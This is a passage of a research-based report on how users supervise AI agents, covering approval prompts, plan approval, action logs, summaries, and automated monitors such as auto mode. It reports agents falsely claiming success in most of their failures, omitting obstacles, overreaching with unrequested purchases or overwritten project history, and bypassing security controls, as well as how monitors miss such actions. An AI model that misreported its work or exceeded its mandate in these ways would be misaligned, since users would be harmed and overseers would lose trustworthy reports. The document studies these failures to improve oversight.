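Departures from an agreed plan made up 11.5% of the failures, which is a reason to doubt the developers' habit of treating the plan as a record of the work. But the shares are based on complaints people posted, so they don't measure how often each kind of failure happens. People post about what annoys them, and an agent that runs all night and leaves a large bill is hard to overlook. Most of the complaints also came from coding forums. Mittal and colleagues looked for active communities for writing, research or administrative work and found only small, largely inactive ones.

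Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents book 100 tickets for the wrong day and add 100 unwanted insurance policies. Users notice 90 of the wrong dates and 10 of the policies, and one in ten of those who notice writes a post. There would then be nine complaints about dates and one about insurance, although the two mistakes are equally common. If users became half as likely to notice each mistake, complaints would halve, just as they would if agents made half as many mistakes.

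Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, and their answers suggest that reports also miss failures people don't recall unprompted. When asked to recall a time an agent had failed them, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and these failures covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read short scenarios, every category was reported by at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it.

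The participants then rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious categories as harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). These categories included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and falsely claiming to have done things.

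This pattern is worrying, but it reflects people's opinions. Nobody tested whether the participants could detect these failures, and some may have judged a failure serious because it would be hard to spot. People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who only thought it plausible. Experience might have taught them what to look for. But anyone who had met the failure and missed it would have reported never experiencing it, so the comparison leaves out the people whose answers would matter most.

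With session logs, users don't have to remember a mistake and post about it, but someone still has to object to it. In a separate project from the experiment with Operator, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. Agents misreported their own work in 22.6% of these episodes. Because an episode counted only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation, this figure leaves out every false report that a developer believed.

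The same rule affects their other results. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% needed an explicit correction from the user. Mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained wouldn't have entered the data, so agents may fix their own mistakes more often than this figure suggests. Ningzhi Tang and colleagues also found that the overall rate of episodes fell over time. Better agents are a plausible reason, but the rate would also fall if users noticed fewer mistakes.

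A partial solution is to count faults without relying on the user. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Some of these sessions also appear in Tang and colleagues' data. The researchers used a program to check for security weaknesses in each change the developers saved to their projects. In 41% of the sessions, the agent had written more than 99% of the saved code. That code introduced about 3.8 times as many weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves. Code that people and agents wrote together introduced only about 1.2 times as many per line as the human code.

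Developers nevertheless kept more of the agent's work when it wrote nearly everything, saving 65% of its lines compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that the agent's code may have suited the task better or the users may have looked at it less carefully. The extra weaknesses make careless review more plausible but don't prove it, because the agent may make more of these mistakes than people do, and people may hand over whole projects when security matters less to them.

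*SWE-chat* comes closer than the other records to a comparison with work done by hand, but it compares different sessions on different jobs. None of these records shows what the same user would have caught by doing the task themselves. To find out, researchers would need to have people alternate between doing and delegating comparable tasks, as in the experiment with Operator, but with their own work and for months. They would also need an independent check of the results, because users' own reports would leave out any mistakes they missed.

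## Confirmation steps and plan approval

A user who isn't watching an agent can still prevent a mistake if the agent stops and asks at the right moment. In the train booking, a question at the payment page would bring the user back while they could still untick the insurance box. But the question has to mention the insurance, and the user has to read the question, which people do less as they are asked more often.

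### What agents ask about

Some agents ask before nearly everything they do. Before August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An agent that works on screens may ask by showing a card. In Osaurus, a program that runs agents on a Mac, the card lists the app, the action, what the agent will click and any text it will type, according to the guide *Computer Use*.

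Others ask only before actions that seem risky. For example, OpenAI's Operator asked before placing an order, but participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were frustrated that it chose among several suitable options without consulting them. Microsoft lets customers name a person the agent can ask for confirmation or more information.

An agent can also present a plan and wait for approval before it starts. Or the user can set standing rules, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money".

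| When the agent asks | What it would ask in the train booking | Chance of revealing the insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | Whether to make each click and entry | Poor, because no click adds the insurance |
| Before risky actions | Whether to pay | Good if the request lists what the total includes, poor if it gives only the total |
| Before starting | Whether to find a Friday train, enter the passengers and pay | None, because the agent hasn't reached the payment page |
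| When a standing rule requires it | Whether to spend money | The same as for risky actions |

If the insurance box on a booking form is already ticked, an agent can leave it ticked without taking any action, so a user could approve every click in the booking without being asked about insurance. Asking for confirmation more often doesn't solve this problem, and it gives the user more to read.

### Lessons from software warnings

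Security researchers studied people's responses to warnings and permission requests long before agents existed. People pay less attention to a message that keeps appearing without anything bad happening, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that found this effect with security dialogs. Studies of Android phones also found that people paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and had a limited understanding of them.

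Inattention and poor understanding need different remedies. Someone who has stopped reading might start again if the message looked different, and research on browser warnings found that presentation affects how people respond. Changing the message's appearance does little for someone who reads it but doesn't understand it.

An agent's requests can be harder to judge than a phone app's. The Android studies concerned access to protected resources, while a coding agent may ask to run a command it has just generated. The user then has to work out what the command would do and whether it is relevant to the task.

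Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about agents' requests for approval. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the time they had and what was at stake. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve only out of fatigue. A "don't ask again" button carries this risk, since a single click made when tired can become a permanent rule.

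### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people read an agent's requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

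Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

About six in seven testers approved the problematic command, even though it appeared in a request they had to answer. They didn't have to search a log for it or remember to check. A confirmation step can therefore show people a mistake at the right time and still fail to make them notice it.

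Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and isn't clear evidence of habituation. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked through fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't give false-alarm rates for early and late in a session, so the drop could mean that testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or just less inclined to flag any command.

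There are other reasons to be cautious about the low catch rate. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and used the result to justify a change it was making. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so some may have assumed that nothing they approved could matter. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

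It is also unclear how well the result carries over from terminal commands to actions on a screen. Most people would find "buy travel insurance for $12" easier to understand than a line of shell code. But a shell command specifies what it will do, whereas a request to click at a certain point on the screen may reveal almost nothing about what the click will do.

Finally, nobody in the study did the tasks by hand, so the 13.6% doesn't show that supervising made people worse at noticing danger. A fair comparison might have given another group written instructions that included the same command and had them carry out the steps themselves. That group might have missed the danger too, since people do paste commands from the internet without reading them.

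### What a 97% approval rate means

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier article. Anthropic thinks most of these requests are probably safe, but it also thinks such a high rate suggests that many users are approving by reflex.

The rate alone can't show that. If one action in 200 is bad, as in the earlier example, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% of requests. Someone who approves 97% rejects six times as many as necessary, but a person who rejected 3% at random, without reading them, would have the same approval rate. To distinguish a cautious supervisor from an inattentive one, researchers need to know which requests deserved rejection, which is why the planted command is much more informative.

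If the testers had rejected 3% of safe requests, as everyday users seem to, their hit rate of 13.6% would give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, compared with 2.49 for the wary user in the earlier example. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people, but it suggests that the testers had trouble telling unsafe requests from safe ones, as well as being reluctant to object.

Many users change their settings to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A confirmation step can't help someone who has turned it off, though some of these users may have had good reasons, such as working on a disposable copy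 of a project.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic counts this as a sign of closer scrutiny. It may well be, but a user can reject a plan without finding a mistake in it. They might want a smaller change or a different method, or remember something they forgot to ask for. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the work hasn't started.

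We can't count the 39% as detection without knowing how many of the rejected plans were bad and how many bad plans were approved. But helping people express a preference is also useful. The people who realised they had a favourite toothpaste only when CowPilot chose another brand could have said so earlier if a plan had shown them that choice.

### Letting software answer the requests

Anthropic responded to what it calls approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with constant approving, by no longer asking users to approve most actions. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

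Auto mode allows some harmless actions, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to another AI model for review. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence the decision. When it blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

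The check is imperfect, particularly when the agent goes beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had done this, and the check missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The model might similarly treat "sort out my trip" as permission to buy insurance.

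Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully. The test with the planted command suggests that few people do. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had blocked only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

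Records from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

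### Approving purchases nobody requested

Automated checks might also help people by leaving them fewer requests to read. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a small test of this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance for $12.

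One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participant to decide. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people approved each overreach when the agent asked.

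| Action that nobody had requested | Asked about every action | Asked after automated review | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
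| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who answered every request blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and refused only about 6% of the actions they needed. That is a d′ of about 1.8, much higher than the rough estimate for the terminal commands. The requests were in plain language and included the amount, the recipient or the data involved. The day was also short, so fatigue had little time to build up.

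The approval request stated what the agent was about to buy, so some people may have knowingly approved the insurance because they thought it was a good idea, especially as the money wasn't real. The approval rates therefore show how often people accepted an unrequested action, which is probably more often than they failed to notice it.

The second group answered ten requests instead of 18 but blocked slightly less overreach (54%). Reducing the number of requests didn't make these people more careful, at least over a few minutes. The experiment may have been too short for a reduction to matter, since answering 18 requests isn't very tiring. Some people may also have been less suspicious because they assumed the software had already stopped anything bad.

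People who set standing rules did worst. They could have blocked all spending or all access to private data in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who answered every request, though the true difference could be from 8 to 32 points. The higher approval rates in the last column are harder to interpret because each person's rules determined which requests they saw.

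Before the simulated day, some people in this group said the assistant should never take certain actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 requests to take those actions. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach a permission system will stop.

### Approving a plan

The user approves a plan only once, before they have answered dozens of other requests. But this only helps if people can recognise a bad plan, and *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found little sign that they could. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the others could only say whether they trusted them.

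Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. They distrusted flawed plans about 13% of the time on average, roughly as often as sound ones, so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart. He and colleagues think the flawed plans misled people by looking plausible, since they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the task.

Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help. One flawed plan put two currency transactions in a single step, which made the agent skip one of them. On this task, 10% to 13% of people who could edit the plan got the right result, compared with none of those who couldn't. But people also damaged plans that had been fine. When the task was to set an alarm, 75% to 82% of people who could edit the plan got the right result, compared with 89% to 95% of those who couldn't.

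These results probably make plan approval look worse than it is. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared, and could take only one action for each main step. Participants had to remember that limit from a tutorial to spot the currency mistake. Most users of a present-day agent would not have to learn such a rule.

The plans also didn't reliably predict what the agent would do. One flawed plan, for paying the credit card, led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it wasn't unreasonable. A sound plan for a trip to Japan succeeded only 6% of the time, because the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent paused at every step of the trip plan so people could check its actions, success rose to 23%, but most people still didn't correct the itinerary.

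Approving a plan may still prevent mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they took part. Problematic actions were less common under the plan-based arrangements, but once one was visible, people who had worked with a plan weren't correspondingly better at stepping in to correct it.

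Plans seem to help mainly by changing what the agent does, more than by making its supervisor more observant, possibly because reading a plan prompts users to fill gaps in their original instruction. Someone who reads "choose the cheapest Friday train" may realise they forgot to say that they need to arrive before noon. A plan can't prompt users about details the agent hasn't encountered yet, such as a ticked box three pages later.

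Chaoran Chen and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended on the controls they had and on whether a risky moment looked like it required judgement. This fits the planted command, which looked like every other request. The study compared kinds of supervision only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether any of them matched doing the task by hand.

Some newer systems let users correct the plan while the agent works. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user edit the remaining steps, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot to mark the right button. The system then revises only the unfinished part of the plan and shows the user the change for approval. The researchers reran 26 desktop tasks that an agent had failed or only partly completed, this time with human corrections. Results improved on 23 tasks, including 17 that were fully completed,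 with an average of about two corrections per task.

Each correction took at most half a minute, which suggests that many of an agent's mistakes are easy to repair. But the paper's first author made them all, and Venkatesan and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound, not typical performance. Some of the improvement may also have come from trying again. The 26 tasks came from 38 that were recorded as failures in another test, and the agent completed the other 12 without help.

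Being able to fix a wrong menu choice in 15 seconds helps ordinary users only if they notice the mistake. In a preliminary study of six people who had used agents or similar tools, most struggled to tell whether the agent was making progress, especially when it repeated an action and little changed on the screen.

### When a question is worth asking

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when users should confirm an agent's work. The model assumes that a mistake invalidates every step after it. For each possible checkpoint, it adds up the expected time to confirm the result, find any mistake, correct it and redo the invalidated steps. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints that takes the least time.

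In simplified form, an early check saves time if

chance of a mistake so far × time the agent would waste by continuing > time the check takes.

Suppose, using Zhou and colleagues' figures for shopping, that an agent takes 20 seconds to add each of eight items to a cart and gets each step right 87.5% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%. Continuing after such a mistake would waste four more steps, or 80 seconds, so a check at the halfway point saves about 33 seconds on average. That is worthwhile if the user can confirm the cart in ten seconds. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the average saving falls to about three seconds.

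In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time when the agent asked for confirmation along the way than when it asked only at the end. The extra checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred to have the extra checks.

In the model, people recognise a mistake whenever they check, but in the researchers' own preliminary study they didn't always do so. Eight people used real agents for five tasks each, and they missed a mistake in five of the 40 trials. The most common mistake was a mismatch between what the agent wrote and what it did. In one case, its list of actions included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A confirmation request that repeated the agent's description would have shown the correct date while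 the user approved the wrong one.

A useful request therefore has to show the state of the page, including anything the user might object to. "Proceed with payment?" gives the person booking the train almost no information. A better request would list each item in the total and the refund terms, such as "two tickets, travel insurance, no refunds". The agent could write this by copying every line of the total, without recognising the insurance as a problem. But the total wouldn't explain a switch to a later train.

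*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching supervision to an action's possible impact. Money transfers, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to other people would each have their own rules. Ordinary browsing might need only a record and a check afterwards. The paper also recommends confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope.

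If an action can be made reversible, the agent may not have to ask first. It can save an email as a draft or move files to the recycle bin, where the user can look at them later. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown that lets the user cancel and an option to undo the action afterwards. Neither idea would help much with a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should ask before it pays.

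Unimportant requests also make important ones less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues in its abstract that asking a tired reviewer too often can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how large this effect is. If the fall from 17% to 5% was due to the number of requests, a warning that came after 50 others prevented less than a third as many mistakes as one that came early. Designers who add a minor question, such as one about cookies, should therefore consider its effect on later warnings as well as the two seconds it takes to click "allow".

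Even the early figure of 17% is low, so asking for approval only rarely can't be enough by itself. A person who sees one request a week may still approve it without reading if it looks like a formality. In Yan's experiment, where the requests named the purchase and its price in plain words, about two-thirds of the people who saw every request refused the insurance.

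## Action logs and summaries

Users have to pay attention to a confirmation step while the agent is working, but they can check an action log afterwards. In the train booking, the log might include a screenshot of the ticked insurance box even if the agent never asked about it. The user would still have to find that screenshot and realise that the box mattered.

### What a log contains

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for supervising a computer-using agent, keeps a detailed log. One panel lists the steps of the agent's plan and, under each step, the agent's actions, the reasons for them and a summary. Clicking an icon beside an action shows the matching screenshot in another panel. When the task ends, the agent adds a final answer and summarises how it reached that answer.

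Reading an action log takes a while, even for a short job. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that took about 19 actions per task on a standard set of desktop tasks. Its failed runs were about 2.4 times as long as its successful ones, so the logs most worth checking also took the longest to read. A 40-minute job could produce a much longer log.

A summary is quicker to read than a full log but may leave out the faulty step. Suppose, for illustration, that a full log takes ten minutes to read and reveals nine in ten faults, while a summary takes one minute and reveals one in ten. The summary reveals slightly more faults per minute of reading, so a busy user could sensibly choose it, even though they would miss nine in ten faults.

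### Four visits to the aquarium

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report three studies of how people check action logs. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online cart, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether a family should buy annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

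The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. The question was how much they would save by buying passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three arrived at the correct answer.

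Invented prices show why the estimate was easy to miss. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and passes for the whole family cost $320. Four visits would cost 4 × (2 × $40 + $30), or $440, so the passes save $120. If the agent guesses $25 for the five-year-old's ticket, it calculates $420 for the visits and a saving of $100.

The answer is $20 too low, but $100 is a believable saving and the arithmetic is correct, so redoing the sum gives the same wrong answer. To find the error, someone has to check where the $25 came from.

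The request also left several choices open. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The aquarium also had separate prices for Washington residents, which visitors could see only by ticking a box. The agent left the box unticked. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time.

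The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it used a children's museum website that listed all its prices on one page. It seems to have taken whichever option the page made easiest, much like the agent that left the insurance box ticked. Reading a list of actions would do little to reveal this kind of mistake, and neither would approving every click. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count might have found more errors.

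People had less trouble with the pizza, which went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. In that attempt, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

Nine of the 12 participants found parts of the log wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to what the agent was doing. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

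The ten wrong answers are a poor guide to how often people miss mistakes in general, because the researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, and some participants may have noticed a problem without being able to fix it. Three of six people missed the estimated price, which is closer to a measure of noticing, but six people are too few to give a reliable rate. Nobody did the calculation entirely by hand for comparison, though someone looking up the youth price themselves would have known that they hadn't found it.

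### Three shorter versions

In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and kept the full log available alongside the summaries.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation version explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. The third version listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct. For example, a search for a Friday train ticket should be limited to Friday. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as assuming that the family won't bring guests to the museum.

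| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People caught the most wrong answers with the list of requirements and assumptions, but they also spent the longest on it. They accepted the right answer every time, so the list seems to have made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher sensitivity in signal-detection terms) rather than more willing to reject answers in general (a lower criterion). However, each summary came with only one right answer.

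The tasks could explain much of the difference, because each kind of summary was shown with a different set of them. One of the wrong answers shown with the list was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in New York had classes before 7 a.m., which a city dweller might doubt immediately. One shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong set of dog genome files, which most people would find much harder to judge. Neighbouring rows in the table also differ by only three judgements, so a few different decisions could have changed the order.

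Participants especially liked seeing the agent's assumptions, because they learned of choices they hadn't known it was making. A user might also learn about the travel insurance this way. Such lists could become more useful as agents make more decisions. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and may proceed on an assumption if the user doesn't answer a question, though it waits for a reply on consequential decisions. But the researchers wrote the study's lists by hand, and an agent may not list the insurance if it hasn't recognised it as a choice.

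### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When people accepted a wrong answer in the second study, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another pointed out that the agent had started on a logical website.

A sensible plan is good evidence that the agent understood the task, but weak evidence that it carried out each step correctly. For example, a plan to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes is sensible whether the agent finds the youth price or makes it up. A flowchart might show the same box in both cases.

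Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, and that its process looks sensible for 76 of the 80 right answers (95%) and 17 of the 20 wrong ones (85%). A user who sees a sensible process should be about 82% sure (76/93) that the answer is right, barely more than the 80% they could have assumed without looking. The process looks wrong for the other seven answers, and there it helps the user much more, because only four of the seven are right and the user's confidence should drop to about 57%.

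Participants did use the agent's process to find mistakes when a step was missing. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the people reviewing a hike had children, as the task required. Participants also struggled when a summary showed too little of the process. They went back to the full log eight times when using the list of requirements, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

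A long log or a large amount of supporting evidence can also make a failed task look successful. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a similar mistake in AI models that grade other agents' work, which treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success.

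### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full log with a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement.

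Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI log and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
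| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because people raised two fewer false alarms. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. For the time people took to find an error, the difference was 41 seconds and the spread was about 62 seconds, which gives 0.67 before the correction and 0.65 after it. The sign is negative (g = −0.65) because the time went down. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

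| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are so wide that the new interface might make people anywhere from much faster to slightly slower at finding errors, and anywhere from moderately less accurate to much more accurate. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero. That increase is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and the calculation seems to treat these as independent even though one person could miss several. The time saving covers only the errors people found. Over all the answers, they saved an average of 12 seconds.

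Still, the change in confidence is worrying. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. People who missed silent defects in the earlier coding experiment were similarly confident.

The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a green check mark. An interface that generated the marks automatically from the same account could have the same problem.

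People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. One question asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The correct answer had three names, but the agent gave only one. A user could confirm everything the agent had found about that person without discovering the other two.

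A general weakness of logs is that they record what the agent did but not what it should have done. Every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said of the agent's search, "I can't really check that."

Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use a browser. Many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces. As in an earlier experiment, several said they wouldn't put in this much effort at home, especially when little was at stake.

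### When the agent's account is wrong

A user who doesn't have time to read the log may rely on the agent's closing message. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failures, and it mentioned no obstacle in 61 of those claims. In six other failures the agent ran out of steps, and in one a content filter stopped it. The agent could have reported failure explicitly, but it never did in roughly 9,100 calls to the model.

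The agent fully completed 290 of 361 tasks (80.3%), and its average score was above the human reference score. When it claimed success, it was right 80.7% of the time, so a user learned almost nothing from the claim that they couldn't have guessed from the agent's overall record. A weaker agent completed 32.1% of the same tasks and was right 44.9% of the time when it claimed success, so its claims were less reliable but more informative.

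The stronger agent's log often showed signs of trouble that its closing message left out. In one failed run, it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," and later declared the task done. In another, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but reported success. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was deceiving people strategically.

Phrases like "not working" and "different approach" are an unreliable sign of failure. They appeared in 83% of the failed runs, but also in 45% of the successful ones. Someone who rejected every run with one of these phrases would catch 59 failures but also reject 131 successes.

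Software can keep checking for these signs after a person would lose patience. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that combines the agent's wording with other measurements, such as how much text it produces and how the screen changes. With a strict limit on false alarms, the monitor flagged 42.3% of failures and 6.6% of successful runs, and half of its correct alarms came at least 31 steps before the end. These alarms could help a user choose which runs to examine, but the monitor works poorly when an agent fails quickly and shows no sign of struggling, as when it leaves one box ticked by mistake.

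More than one system makes false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured them on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly announced completion, false success claims made up 75.8% of failures. The rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a November test of agents that keep building on their own code, found that the agents reported 52% of their failed steps as complete, without mentioning any failed check or missing requirement. Steps reported this way failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. Two Claude models named gaps more often than the others, in 68% and 52% of their failed steps. But in one run by Claude Fable 5.1, a checking program flagged 11 problems and the agent judged them acceptable.

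Better models don't necessarily give more complete reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

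### Looking at the result instead

The participant who believed that the cart held three items could have discovered the mistake by opening the cart. Checks like this are often quicker than reading a log, and they don't depend on the agent's account. They can also reveal a common kind of failure, a missing, incomplete or misdirected change to a tool such as a calendar or email. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents on realistic tasks, 95.4% of unsuccessful runs involved this kind of failure, often after plausible intermediate work.

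TaskVM, which Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Task-State Governance*, builds this kind of check into the display. Suppose a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay the same. TaskVM lists the values the user wants, the facts the agent must not change, and what the applications currently show. Before marking the job as complete, the system uses a separate AI to check new screenshots rather than relying only on the agent's claim.

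In an automated test, TaskVM met every condition on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. The improvement is small, but it suggests that checking the applications can prevent some mistakes without relying on the user's attention.

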